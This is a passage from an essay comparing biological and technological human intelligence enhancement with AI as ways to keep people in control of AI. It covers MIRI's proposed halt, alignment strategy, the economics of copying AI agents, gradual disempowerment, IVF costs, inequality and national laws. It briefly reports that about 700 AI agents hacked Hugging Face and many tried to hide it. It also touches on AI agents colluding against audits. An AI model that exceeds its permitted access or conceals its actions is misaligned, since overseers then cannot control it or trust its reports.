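So far the evidence for this is weak. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* points out that millions of people have an IQ above 145 and almost none of them work on AI risk, even now that everyone has heard of AI. Some leading AI scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have publicly warned about the risk, but many equally able researchers continue to build more powerful systems. People seven standard deviations above average might behave differently, but no clear trend among existing people suggests it. tsvibt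 called the objection a good question and still expected enhancement to be valuable, but also wanted society to encourage other qualities, for example through good parenting.

If millions of geniuses were already curing diseases and making energy cheap, companies would also find it harder to justify a dangerous AI by promising the same benefits. But those geniuses wouldn't exist for decades, and companies competing for profit or power would still have a motive to build it.

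When critics say that society directs clever people towards harmful work, tsvibt replies that fixing this is also a hard problem that needs more brainpower. That may be true in the long run, but the extra brainpower won't help if people finish the harmful work first.

### Values and power

MIRI's founders once assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. They set up the institute in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, and changed course around 2003 after Yudkowsky decided the assumption was wrong. The "pre-aligned" claim is the weaker one that people start with decent motives and that a modest increase in intelligence probably wouldn't remove them.

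This is plausible for an average person, but a team with great power also has to worry about its worst members. Suppose that 2% of people would try to seize control if they had an unusually good chance of succeeding. In a team of 50, the chance of including at least one of them is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

The other 49 would have similar abilities and could resist. This is an advantage over AI, because thousands of copies of an AI may share the same flaw. But tsvibt warns that the first enhanced people might form a close community, make the same errors and stop checking one another. Society might also trust them too much because they were obviously clever.

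Yudkowsky and Soares call the fear of a power grab "entirely reasonable". They expect to manage the risk by enhancing people slowly, starting with those who are visibly altruistic, and by putting them in a well-designed institution. This would suit adults, but a genetic programme that enhanced embryos would have to create the children before anyone could observe their characters.

tsvibt rejects any attempt to reserve enhancement for good people, as both impractical and morally fraught, and assumes that everyone could have access. The alignment team would then consist of suitable volunteers from a large enhanced population. This is a more realistic way to find altruistic researchers, but it leaves everyone who was unsuitable free to do something else with the same abilities.

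The early users might not be typical either. People willing to use a controversial technology on themselves or their children may be more reckless or more dismissive of rules than average, and they might pass those attitudes on. Enhanced children who face hostility could also come to care less about society.

A commenter on *New cause area* suggests offering free enhancement only to people who also accept a moral improvement, such as greater empathy. The commenter admits that somebody would have to decide what counts as moral improvement. Parents would also be choosing for children who couldn't volunteer, and geneticists don't yet know how to select reliably for the relevant personality traits.

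tsvibt illustrates the danger with a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength. If the child also had an adult's self-control, little harm would follow, but strength alone would be disastrous. Uploading would make the problem far worse. In the discussion of MIRI's 2024 update, one commenter argues that even the nicest person could destroy humanity by accident if they became superintelligent and lived through millions of years of subjective time. Another proposes raising many different minds slowly together, so that no one gets far ahead. Yudkowsky and Soares's preference for modest biological gains avoids most of this danger, because a person with an IQ of 205 still has one body and thinks at roughly human speed.

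### Could a halt last long enough?

MIRI wants the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require each member to prevent any work within its borders that materially advances towards superintelligence. Only members could own chips that could lead to superintelligence, and they would have to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against countries that did not join. Soares said on a podcast in October 2026 that he could imagine supporting air strikes on Canadian data centres if those centres had a real chance of producing a superintelligence.

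The draft compares it with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has been in force since 1970. That example shows that governments can restrict a dangerous technology for more than half a century, but not completely. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, although the treaty recognises only five. The world has survived those failures so far, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, it would not survive a single failure to prevent its development.

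A halt would also have to be unusually long. One participant in the *Relitigating* discussion understands Yudkowsky to hope for an extra decade or two at most. A 20-year halt starting in 2027 would end in 2047, when a child conceived in 2030 would be about 16. The genetic plan therefore requires either a longer halt than its best-known supporter may expect or a much faster way to enhance people.

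MIRI admitted in 2024 that its policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but chose it because every other plan looked worse. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) describes continued lobbying for a halt and reports that the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson endorsed a treaty banning superintelligence. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and in many cases tried to hide it. Soares also took hope from this incident, because it made the danger visible without any known lasting harm. None of these developments is an agreement between governments.

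The AI theorist Wei Dai has criticised the way MIRI argues for a halt. Dai argues that if institutions can't recognise real progress on alignment, as Yudkowsky says, then policymakers also can't recognise that Yudkowsky is right about how difficult it is. Dai would put more weight on other reasons to slow down. This seems sensible, since a halt justified by one technical claim could collapse as soon as a company announces an apparent breakthrough.

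*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also considers a way to gain time without a treaty, in which countries keep one another's AI at a safe level by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects. Enhancement could continue under this arrangement too, but only if the threats remained credible for decades.

### Aligning AI first

The opposite plan is to align AI first and then use it to improve people. A commenter on *New cause area* defends this order, arguing that an aligned superintelligence would develop enhancement faster and more safely than humans could. Many AI researchers accept the first half of this plan. Yudkowsky and Soares write that researchers who find alignment too difficult naturally hope that AI will do their "alignment homework".

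*Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* criticises MIRI's plan, as of about 2013, to build a safe, world-changing AI. Dai had suggested in 2004 that MIRI study human intelligence amplification instead, and later proposed cloning or embryo selection to produce more people of von Neumann's ability. Yudkowsky considered enhancing people first but mildly preferred working on AI. Other participants in the discussion dispute how far MIRI ever intended to build such a system itself. One who has spent time with its researchers for about a decade thinks that, in hindsight, enhancement looks like a much better bet.

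The AI-first plan would be much faster, since it doesn't require a worldwide halt or waiting for children to grow up. If it succeeded, scientists could then test genetic changes slowly, because people would no longer need extra intelligence to survive. But failure might cause human extinction.

Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve a problem that the best human researchers can't would already be smart enough to be dangerous. They also think people couldn't check its answer. A computer can verify a mathematical proof line by line, but no comparable test shows whether a superintelligence will still pursue the right aims once it has the power to do otherwise. Researchers could test weaker systems and ask several AIs to look for flaws in one another's proposals. That should catch some errors, though AIs with similar training might miss the same ones. Agents that try to hide a hack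 are also poorly suited to work that nobody can verify.

One compromise is to use AI for biology before or during a halt. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that AI designed specifically for biotechnology might speed up enhancement. A more capable general system would help more, but waiting for it would increase the risk of stopping too late. In the 2024 MIRI discussion, a commenter suggested looking for models with superhuman ability in neuroscience and little ability elsewhere. Such narrow tools could shorten the years of laboratory work before the first child is conceived, but not the 25 years that follow.

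## How each path would change the balance of power between humans and machines

Numbers and speed may matter more than intelligence in whether enhancement could keep humans in charge, though debates on the question mostly compare how clever humans and AI might become. Raising and educating a researcher takes about 25 years, however gifted the child, while an AI company with a spare computer can start another copy of a trained model in minutes.

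The table compares the paths with AI working alone. The IQ figures come from the earlier calculations for choosing among ten embryos and for a polygenic score ten standard deviations above average.

| Path | Earliest large effect | Likely ceiling | Speed of thought | Ease of copying | Cost of one more mind | Who controls the equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | None likely, as the gain is small | About 7 IQ points | Human | None; each child grows up separately | IVF, testing and an upbringing | Clinics, but only until birth |
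| Editing and laboratory-made eggs or sperm | 2055 to 2075, after development and childhood | About 50 IQ points, if genetic effects keep adding up | Human | DNA only; each child must learn everything afresh | Perhaps $100,000 and an upbringing | Laboratories, but only until birth |
| Brain implants | Unknown; no healthy person has become smarter | Unclear, as the brain is the bottleneck | Human, with faster messages at best | The device, but not the person | A device and brain surgery | The manufacturer, through updates |
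| Human-AI teams | Already here | The AI's level, once the person can't correct it | As fast as the person can check | The AI half only | A salary and the AI's running costs | Mostly AI companies |
| Whole brain emulation | Unknown; nobody has copied a mammal's brain | At least the person copied | Set by the computer | Easy, as with any software | Computer time, after the first scan | Whoever owns the computer |
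| AI alone | Already here | None known | Much faster than human in mathematics | Easy | Roughly $2 to $10 an hour | AI companies and data-centre owners |

The dates are the least certain entries. The 2055 figure assumes that parents conceive the first strongly enhanced child in 2030. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) allows 15 to 30 years before genetic enhancement is in wide use and at least 20 more before the children contribute to science, which gives 2060 to 2075. The essay argues that biology is slower and far more heavily regulated than AI, where companies can release a new model within days of finishing it.

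Biological enhancement does best in the last column because, once an enhanced child is born, no company can switch off the child's intelligence, raise its price or change its aims with an update. People can already get extra ability from an AI, but on terms that someone else sets.

### 440 working years in 88 hours

The clearest public example of what copying can do is OpenAI's solution of a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wanted to know since the 1930s whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Roughly 10,000 AI agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. At 2,000 working hours a year, that comes to

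10,000 × 88 = 880,000 agent-hours ≈ 440 working years

The true figure is probably lower, because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems during the run. An agent-hour is also not equivalent to an hour of a mathematician's time. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. This works out to about 148,000 tokens per agent-hour, or 1,850 words a minute, more than ten times as fast as people talk. But many of those words must have gone into dead ends or ideas that other agents were also trying, and a mathematician may make more progress in an hour of thinking that produces only one written line.

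The result on an easier problem that OpenAI set at the same time suggests that the agents got a lot done per hour. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. That is about 5,000 agent-hours, or two and a half working years for one person. Human specialists had spent far longer on the question without answering it, though the agents could read what those specialists had published.

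OpenAI's staff also steered the work by choosing the problems, giving the agents the Euler result, and using another AI tool to pass the best ideas between groups. They could not have followed the reasoning as it happened, because reading everything the agents wrote, at 240 words a minute, would take one person more than 3,000 working years. OpenAI could trust the result because the agents' proof went into Lean, where a computer checked it, which took only another 17 hours.

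Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". If it was $5 million, each agent-hour cost about $5.70, excluding the much larger cost of developing the model. In 2022, the Brookings Institution estimated that raising an American child to 17 would cost about $310,000. Adding tsvibt's rough estimate of $100,000 for the genetics gives $410,000 for one enhanced person, before university. The same money would buy 36 working years of agent time, available at once.

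The episode also shows why it matters who owns the machines. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working together on closely related problems and had used OpenAI's products. Buckmaster has publicly questioned whether OpenAI followed a direction it had learned about from their work. OpenAI says its staff and agents saw none of that work, though it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. Either way, the pair were competing with a company whose products they used, and which could run thousands of copies of an internal model it described as "significantly more capable" than the best one available to its customers.

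### When numbers beat brilliance

Suppose a genius has a 50% chance of solving a problem and an AI agent has a chance of 0.1%. If N agents try independently, each with a chance p, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

About 700 agents would match the genius, and 10,000 would almost certainly solve the problem. A company can start 10,000 agents in an afternoon, but nobody knows how to produce another genius on demand.

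Making many attempts at a problem helps only if each attempt has some chance of success. tsvibt argues for enhancement on the grounds that some philosophical problems are beyond everyone now alive, so a million people would do no better than one. The attempts must also be reasonably independent, but agents running on the same model tend to miss the same things. Telling groups of agents to try different approaches, as OpenAI did, helps somewhat.

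Someone also has to recognise the right answer. Of the 10,000 agents in the example, about ten would be right and 9,990 wrong. A reviewer who correctly judged 99% of answers would accept about ten right answers and 100 wrong ones, so only about one accepted answer in eleven would be right. The proof checker Lean removes this difficulty in mathematics. Nobody has an equivalent for alignment or foreign policy, where exceptional human judgement would be most valuable.

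Faster hardware helps when each step of an argument depends on the one before, while adding agents doesn't help much. Bostrom points out in *Superintelligence* that transistors work ten million times faster than neurons. Today's AI has nowhere near that advantage over a person, because a language model performs billions of operations to produce each word. Still, if a future system thought a thousand times as fast as a person, it would do ten years of thinking in 88 hours.

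Such a system would still have to wait for the rest of the world, because cells would grow and ministers would reach agreement no faster than before. Speed is a huge advantage in mathematics, programming and hacking, and a smaller one in medicine or diplomacy. In a conflict, the faster side could act, see what happened and act again before the slower side had understood the first move. A person with an IQ of 205 would understand that move better than anyone alive today, but might still respond too late.

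### Bostrom's ceiling

Bostrom thinks biological enhancement could be powerful. He argues that evolution turned apes into humans without any foresight, and that there is no reason to suppose it stopped at the best possible brain. Genetic methods might produce an exceptionally intelligent population, which he counts as at least a weak form of superintelligence. But those people would still be limited by the speed of neurons and the size of the skull, and would need two decades to grow up. Machines have none of these limits, so Bostrom expects the most radical forms of superintelligence to be artificial.

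Enhancement would also help people build their machine successors sooner, especially if, as Bostrom imagines, the average person became the equal of Alan Turing. On this view, that would be the main long-run effect of enhancement.

One reply is that people don't have to stay ahead of machines for long to do a great deal of good. Suppose the arrival of superintelligence involves five decisions, such as whether to release a particular system, and each carries a 10% chance of a fatal mistake. The chance of getting through all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If wiser people halved the risk at each decision, that chance would rise to 77%, even if machines overtook them a week after the last decision.

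Bostrom largely agrees, and explains why an earlier deadline need not cancel the benefit. Some dangers grow with time, like a soldier's risk of being shot while looking over a parapet. Others come from a single crossing, like a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the risk. Bostrom thinks superintelligence may be more like the minefield, so the risk would depend on how well people have prepared. If superintelligence arrives sooner only because all research has sped up, researchers will have done the same amount of safety work by then, and the people using that work will be more capable.

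Bostrom makes an exception for anything that people learn mainly from experience. If a new weapon gave every future war a one-in-ten chance of ending humanity, countries would need decades to get into the habit of peace, and cleverer scientists would only shorten the time they had. He puts the control of superintelligence in the other category, because nobody can practise on one beforehand and the work depends on foresight. That seems right for the theory of control but less so for treaties and regulators, which also have to be ready and depend on trust that governments build slowly.

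Timing is a bigger problem for the reply. In 2014 Bostrom expected genetic enhancement to have no significant effect on society before the middle of the century, and that still looks about right. If the critical decisions come in the next ten years, today's adults will make them, and the only substantial enhancement available will be AI. They would be taking advice from the same kind of system they were trying to judge. This could still be better than unaided judgement, especially if several unrelated systems gave the same advice, but it falls far short of the independent wisdom Bostrom had in mind.

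### When the mind becomes software

Whole brain emulation is the extreme case, because it would give human minds the two great advantages of machines. In Bostrom's outline, technicians preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices and photograph them under microscopes. Software traces the connections between neurons and builds a three-dimensional map. Programmers combine the map with models of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the result on a powerful computer. A transhumanist *FAQ* from 1998 used the term "weak superintelligence" for a human-like mind that runs faster than a brain, and gave an uploaded person as an example.

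The FlyWire consortium's map of a whole fruit fly brain, published in 2024, contains about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Software did most of the tracing, but people spent an estimated 33 years of combined work correcting it. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons, so correcting its map at that rate would take some 20 million years of work. AI should reduce that work enormously, though it would have to do almost all of the correcting.

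Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the fly map into a simple working model, which correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in tasting and feeding. They assumed every neuron had the same basic electrical properties, and their model couldn't learn.

Work on mice is further behind. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about a five-hundredth of the brain, with some 500 million connections. Later that year, American and Japanese researchers simulated an entire mouse cortex of about nine million neurons on the Fugaku supercomputer, which took around half a minute to simulate one second of activity. The researchers filled in the connections from general statistics rather than copying them from a particular mouse.

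A complete map of a brain might not be enough to emulate it. tsvibt notes that scientists understand some of what happens in a neuron in under a second, but little about changes that take more than about five seconds, which thinking also depends on. The structures beneath the cortex have a lot to do with what a person wants, and they would be harder to model than the cortex because their physiology varies more. An early emulation might therefore reason well but have damaged motives. Bostrom expects the research to produce a crude, "distorted human-ish mind" before a faithful copy, and probably brain-inspired AI before either.

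If faithful copies did become possible, their power would depend partly on what they could earn. The economist Robin Hanson analyzes this in *The Age of Em* (2016), where an "em" is an emulated person. If an emulated engineer earned $50 an hour and cost $5 an hour to run, anyone who made a second copy would gain $45 an hour, so people would keep making copies. The copies would compete for work, and wages would fall until they barely covered the cost of hardware and electricity. Hanson expects most ems to be copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people, in an economy that might double in size every month or so. Ordinary humans could not live on such wages and would need investments or support from others.

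Hanson's conclusion requires that owners be free to copy ems and compete with one another. A government could limit copying or set a minimum wage for ems, as governments do for people. Firms would then have a strong reason to move to a country without such rules, and they could move their ems easily because ems are software.

AI makes the outlook for ems worse than Hanson's wage argument implies. An emulation has to reproduce a brain's workings to do an engineer's job, while an AI only has to do the job. Emulation would make human minds faster and more numerous, but if an AI costs $1 an hour, nobody will pay $5 for an em. An em would also be more vulnerable than any employee, since the computer's owner could pause, delete or copy it without consent.

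### Being needed

Paid work gives people power as well as income. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that people could lose control of their societies without any AI rebelling, a process they call gradual disempowerment. Institutions treat people reasonably well partly because they depend on them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. If AI can do nearly all of this better and more cheaply, that dependence disappears.

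None of the steps has to look like a mistake. A company replaces its analysts with AI because its competitors have. A government that now gets most of its revenue from AI companies pays more attention to them and less to voters. Films, news and even friends increasingly come from AI, so people get used to AI doing what humans used to do. Each change makes the next one easier, and people may become unable to reverse them.

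The computer scientist David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, gives a historical version of this argument in an interview with Robert Wiblin. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he says. He argues that countries that educated their citizens and gave them a vote built stronger armies and economies, so democracy spread more through competition than through moral progress.

States that live on oil are a partial test of what happens when rulers depend less on their people. Their rulers need fewer taxpayers, and many of them are autocrats. Norway is an exception, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil, which suggests institutions can survive the loss of this dependence if they are already strong enough. Pensioners are another apparent exception, since they are mostly not needed for work and do well in many countries. But they vote alongside workers who expect to retire,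 and it's less clear what would protect them if nobody were needed for work.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. They include plenty of feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the process, so society slides towards disaster "without meaningful opposition". Jedlička argues that people would interpret what was happening, organise and fight back, perhaps long before AI could replace them. Jedlička also expects the anticipation of powerful AI to cause upheavals, much as a rumour of insolvency can cause a run on a healthy bank.

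This is a fair criticism of any smooth forecast, but people's ability to resist also depends on their being needed. A strike works because the employer loses output, and a mutiny works because the general has no other soldiers. Both would fail against an employer or general who relied on machines. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest for the next few years, while people can still withhold something valuable, and resistance during that time could decide what happens later.

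Could enhancement keep people needed? In ordinary jobs it would buy very little time. An employer won't pay a person more than an AI would charge for the same work. If the AI charges $10 for what a person does in an hour, the person can earn at most $10 an hour. Tripling the person's output raises the limit to $30. If the AI's price halves every year, the number of years before the limit is back to $10 is

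log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6

The advantage from a tenfold increase in output would last 3.3 years, so a child enhanced as an embryo to be ten times as productive would lose all of it before starting school.

People would be needed for longer in work that AI couldn't do at any price. Checking AI's output is the usual example, though a reviewer is useful only while the errors they fix outweigh the right answers they spoil. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that if a generation loses the independent judgement to verify AI's work, AI will end up verifying AI, and errors the systems share will go unnoticed. The paper recommends publicly funded "flight simulators for work", in which experts would handle invented emergencies to maintain their skills. It also recommends that governments treat tools that augment people as public infrastructure, like literacy.

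Training of this kind could begin now, which makes it a more promising way than genetics to preserve human oversight. But it would keep only a limited number of experts in demand. If governments and companies still depended on a few thousand brilliant reviewers, they would have a reason to treat those reviewers well, but no new reason to care about everyone else.

The law can also make people necessary. Courts require human jurors and elections require human voters, even if a machine could do either job well. Such rules protect people of any ability, so they address Kulveit's worry more directly than raising IQ does. But they last only while someone enforces them. Smarter citizens might be quicker to notice that officials were approving whatever an AI recommended, but they would still need enough allies to stop it.

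### Ball's case for fusion

Dean Ball, an American policy writer who worked on AI in the White House in 2025, thinks tools and laws will not be enough. In *Humanity's Next Leap* (2024), he predicts that everyone will soon have the equivalent of a company of ten people at their disposal, then a hundred, then a thousand. He expects these AI workers to deal with one another in ways their owners can't follow in detail. Ball finds it hard to imagine people keeping their "collective grasp on the world" without several breakthroughs separate from AI, including a much closer fusion of people and machines.

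Ball hopes that AI will change what people are able to think, as writing did. Before people could write a thought down and look at it, they could hardly follow a long chain of reasoning. He mostly has in mind devices that need no surgery, such as earphones that pick up electrical activity from the brain. An AI with access to those signals might notice connections between ideas that the user had only half formed, and use practical knowledge that the user had never put into words. He allows that a better way of displaying information might be enough.

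This is a more promising idea than Musk's faster link, because it aims to change what people can understand. Writing is an encouraging precedent, and it worked without touching the brain. But electrical signals recorded from outside the skull are crude, and nobody has shown that an AI could read half-formed ideas from them. *AI as IA* (2025) is more cautious about fusion in general. It argues that the reasons for merging with AI will probably get stronger as AI makes people obsolete in more activities, but that the technical obstacles are large enough that ordinary AI tools will remain the main option for some time.

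Ball's comparison with a company also shows how people might keep control without understanding everything. The head of a thousand-person firm relies on audits, departments that check each other, and the power to dismiss people, rather than reading every email. A person with a thousand AI agents could use similar methods, provided the agents didn't collude and the person in charge could still tell when an audit had failed.

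Competition is a harder problem for Ball. He expects people who merge with AI to outcompete those who don't, "perhaps comically so". But the same competition would favour AI with no person attached, unless the person kept contributing something the AI couldn't get elsewhere. He suggests this could be practical knowledge that people have never written down, but an AI connected to enough brains could presumably learn that too.

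Ball believes that merging should be each person's choice, and he is sceptical of early regulation. But he doubts that markets alone would leave people free to refuse, and concludes that governments will eventually have to protect those who do. The economy would no longer need these people's work, and according to Duvenaud, governments have rarely had much reason to protect people in that position.

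## Who would be enhanced: price, law and inequality

Few people can get a cognitive enhancement yet, because most can't afford one or don't qualify. Choosing an embryo for its predicted intelligence costs thousands of dollars on top of IVF, and only trial volunteers with severe disabilities can get a Neuralink implant. If a small group adopts a method first, even a modest gain would give its children a disproportionate share of the highest intelligence test scores. Whether this harms everyone else depends mostly on what those children do with their ability and how soon other families get the same chance.

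### What it costs

Nucleus charges $8,999 to screen up to 20 embryos, according to NDTV's *Controversy erupts as US startup offers opportunity to genetically optimise future babies*. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, puts the company's package of screening and IVF at about $40,000. Orchid, which doesn't predict intelligence, charges $2,500 per embryo. The most expensive screening costs $50,000, excluding IVF, according to NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026).

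One cycle of IVF costs $15,000 to $20,000 in the United States, according to the American Society for Reproductive Medicine's *Evaluating the Trump Administration’s Initiative on IVF*. Many patients need several cycles. The US Department of Health and Human Services (2024) cites a survey of Californian clinics in which patients paid an average of $24,000 per cycle and $61,000 per successful outcome.

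A couple who already have ten embryos would therefore pay Nucleus about $1,300 for each of the 7 or so IQ points they can expect. A couple who could conceive naturally would also have to pay for IVF. At five embryos a cycle, they would need two cycles, for a total of $39,000 to $49,000, or $5,600 to $7,000 a point. Preventing lead poisoning in other people's children reportedly costs less than $1 a point.

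Fifteen US states require insurers to cover IVF, but HHS notes that these mandates don't apply to self-insured employers' plans, which cover 61% of workers. The Trump administration's 2025 initiative cut the price of some fertility drugs and encouraged employers to offer separate fertility cover, without requiring or subsidising it. ASRM (2026) said the draft rule the administration published in May would not yet fulfil the president's promise of free IVF.

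American clinics reported 100,158 IVF babies for 2024, nearly 3% of births, according to ASRM's *For the First Time, More Than 100,000 Babies Born Through IVF* (2026). Access is uneven, however. USAFacts' *How many IVF babies are born in the US?* puts the 2022 share at 6.2% in Massachusetts and less than 1% in the lowest states. Massachusetts has required insurers to cover IVF since 1987, which probably explains some of the difference, although the state is also rich and has many older mothers.

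Very few IVF patients buy polygenic screening. NPR reports that by May 2026 screening companies had scored embryos for hundreds of prospective parents, and dozens or possibly hundreds of babies had been born from them. In *Fertility Institute of Hawaii Joins Nucleus IVF+ Network*, Nucleus Genomics claims a waiting list of more than 3,000 patients. Many customers care mainly about disease. One couple told NPR they wanted to avoid passing on the husband's type 1 diabetes.

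A healthy person can't yet buy a Neuralink implant at any price, because the company chooses trial participants by medical need. AI tools are far easier to get. Anyone with a phone can use a chatbot for free, though the best models cost more and companies keep some for themselves.

### A small group at the top

Suppose a random 1% of children gained 15 IQ points and the spread of their scores stayed the same. Their average would be 115, so a score of 145 would be two standard deviations above it instead of three. About 2.275% of them would exceed 145, compared with 0.135% of everyone else. In a population of one million, that gives

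enhanced: 10,000 × 0.02275 ≈ 228 people

others: 990,000 × 0.00135 ≈ 1,337 people

enhanced share: 228 ÷ (228 + 1,337) ≈ 15%

With a gain of 7 points, 0.565% of the enhanced group, or 57 people, would score above 145. They would be about 4% of everyone above that score. The next table gives the same calculation for other scores, and for the 50 points that laboratory-made eggs and sperm might one day add.

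| Gain for 1% of births | Share of people above 130 | Share above 145 | Share above 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 points | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| 15 points | 7% | 15% | 30% |
| 50 points | 29% | 83% | 99% |

Real buyers would be richer and better educated than a random 1%, and their children would probably score above average anyway. If those children averaged 110 without selection, they would already make up 7% of people above 145, and a 7-point gain would raise their share to 19%. Most of that increase would occur because the gain adds to an advantage the children already had.

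These are shares of test scores, which would correlate only loosely with wealth and power. Herasight itself estimates that choosing the best of ten embryos adds just 0.11 standard deviations to family income. One per cent of American births is also about 36,000 children a year, at least a hundred times the total number of screened babies so far.

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) considered what would happen at three levels of adoption, which they called a marginal fertility practice, an elite advantage and a new normal.

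| Share of births | Best of 10 embryos | Best of 100 embryos | Repeated selection in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.25% | Little effect beyond public controversy | A noticeable minority in the most selective jobs | Enhanced people dominate elite science, law, medicine and engineering |
| 10% | A large fraction of Harvard undergraduates | Enhanced people dominate those professions within a generation | "Posthumanity" |
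| Over 90% | Substantial growth in education and income | Scores typical of eminent scientists become at least ten times as common | "Posthumanity" |

The formula supports their middle row. At 10% adoption and their assumed gain of 11.5 points, enhanced people would make up 51% of people with IQs above 145. With the 7-point gain available from today's scores, they would make up 32%. A small gain could therefore change who gets into the best universities, but only if far more parents used IVF.

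### Outranking others and helping them

Some advantages are worth having only because other people lack them. Economists call these positional goods. If everyone grew five centimetres taller, nobody would find it easier to get into a basketball team, and everyone would need more cloth and food. Other advantages benefit even people who don't have them. A scientist who develops a vaccine protects strangers, regardless of how they rank among other scientists.

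Intelligence gives both kinds of advantage. Suppose two children of equal expected ability compete for one university place, worth $100,000 to either family, and the place goes to the one with the higher IQ. Each child has a 50% chance. If one family pays $9,000 for 7 extra IQ points, its child's chance rises to 63%, because the difference between two people's scores has a standard deviation of about 21 points. The extra 13 percentage points are worth $13,000, so paying makes sense. The other family has the same reason to pay, whether or not the first has paid. If both pay, each child's chance is 50% again and each family is $9,000 poorer.

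But both children are also 7 points more intelligent. If this is worth more than $9,000 to them and everyone who benefits from their work, the race has done some good. Bostrom argued in 2003 that governments should encourage enhancements that help society as a whole and withhold support from those that merely change people's rank.

If enhanced people became inventors, most of the gain would go to others. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators captured only about 2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001, and most of the rest went to consumers. But a child conceived in 2030 would start research around 2055, when AI may be making most discoveries. If so, the shared benefit of enhancement would shrink, while families could still be competing for whatever places and honours people reserved for one another.

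### Fukuyama's fear and Buchanan's answer

The best-known warning about inequality is in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. He thinks equal rights depend on the belief that people share a human nature that matters more than their differences in beauty, colour or intelligence. He warns that if some families could buy their children a superior nature, those children might claim superior rights.

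The philosopher Allen Buchanan replies that rights don't increase with ability. Someone who can reason and answer for their actions has full moral standing, and being better at either doesn't add to it, so Isaac Newton had no more right to life than his neighbours. This seems correct as ethics, but it doesn't show how enhanced people would behave. Slave owners denied rights to people whose inferiority they only imagined, and a measurable difference would give anyone with similar motives a better excuse.

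Later critics worry about attitudes as much as rights. The philosopher Michael Sandel argues that people share their good fortune partly because they know that talent is luck. If parents chose their children's talents, the successful might feel they owed less to others. The bioethicist James Tabery told NPR that children could also suffer if parents who had paid for intelligence blamed them for doing badly at school. The risk is real at present because a high score shifts the odds only slightly, so many buyers will be disappointed.

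Buchanan argues for wide access to enhancement by comparing it to literacy, which once belonged to a small elite. Governments eventually taught almost everyone to read, partly because literate workers and soldiers made their countries stronger. He expects governments to see a similar interest in spreading useful enhancements, and recommends an international body to speed up their distribution. tsvibt also wants genetic methods to be available to all parents, who would decide for themselves whether to use them. Fukuyama conceded that a society could respond to genetic inequality by using the same technology to help those at the bottom.

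*Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, whose author declares conflicts of interest, compares embryo selection to the mobile phone, which cost $12,000 in 1982, in today's money, and now costs $50. The price of reading a genome has fallen even faster, from about $100 million in 2000 to around $100. But the essay acknowledges that the price of IVF has barely changed in 25 years. If laboratory-made eggs can be made to work, they could remove the need for the hormone injections and surgery that account for much of that price.

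Embryo selection also differs from phones in timing. Someone who couldn't afford a phone in 1982 could buy a better one later, but parents can't select an embryo for a child who has already been born. If rich families gained access 15 years before everyone else, the gap between rich and other children born in those years would last their whole lives, even after the procedure became free.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow points out that the gap could also run between generations. If the technology keeps improving, each year's children will be better enhanced than the previous year's, and people enhanced in 2040 may be obsolete by 2060. Wide access would make this worse, because more of each child's younger competitors would have the latest version.

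### Four legal systems

The United States, the United Kingdom and China have very different rules on embryo selection, but all three prevent parents from having an edited baby. Mexico is more permissive, mainly because it has no national law dedicated to assisted reproduction.

| Country | Choosing embryos for intelligence | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Brain implants |
|---|---|---|---|
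| United States | Legal | Blocked, because the drug regulator can't consider applications | Need the regulator's approval for a medical use |
| United Kingdom | Illegal for clinics | Illegal | Same rules as other medical devices |
| China | Not permitted, as embryo testing must have a medical reason | A crime, with up to seven years in prison | Need medical approval; the state promotes the industry |
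| Mexico | No dedicated national law | No dedicated national law, though Mexico City's criminal code restricts gene alteration to fighting serious disease | Same rules as other medical devices |

American law treats choices about embryos as private. So far the main official objection to Nucleus's IQ predictions has come from the advertising industry's own regulator, which can only recommend changes. Congress stopped heritable editing in 2015 by forbidding the Food and Drug Administration to spend money reviewing applications, and it has repeatedly renewed the restriction. Scientists can still edit embryos in privately funded research, as Egli's laboratory did.

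British clinics may test embryos only for serious medical conditions and a few related purposes, such as finding a tissue match for a sick sibling. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that couples were getting around this by using data-protection law to obtain their embryos' raw DNA data, then sending it to Herasight in the United States for ranking. A clinic can't lawfully use an IQ ranking to choose which embryo to transfer, but it may not know why a patient prefers one healthy embryo to another.

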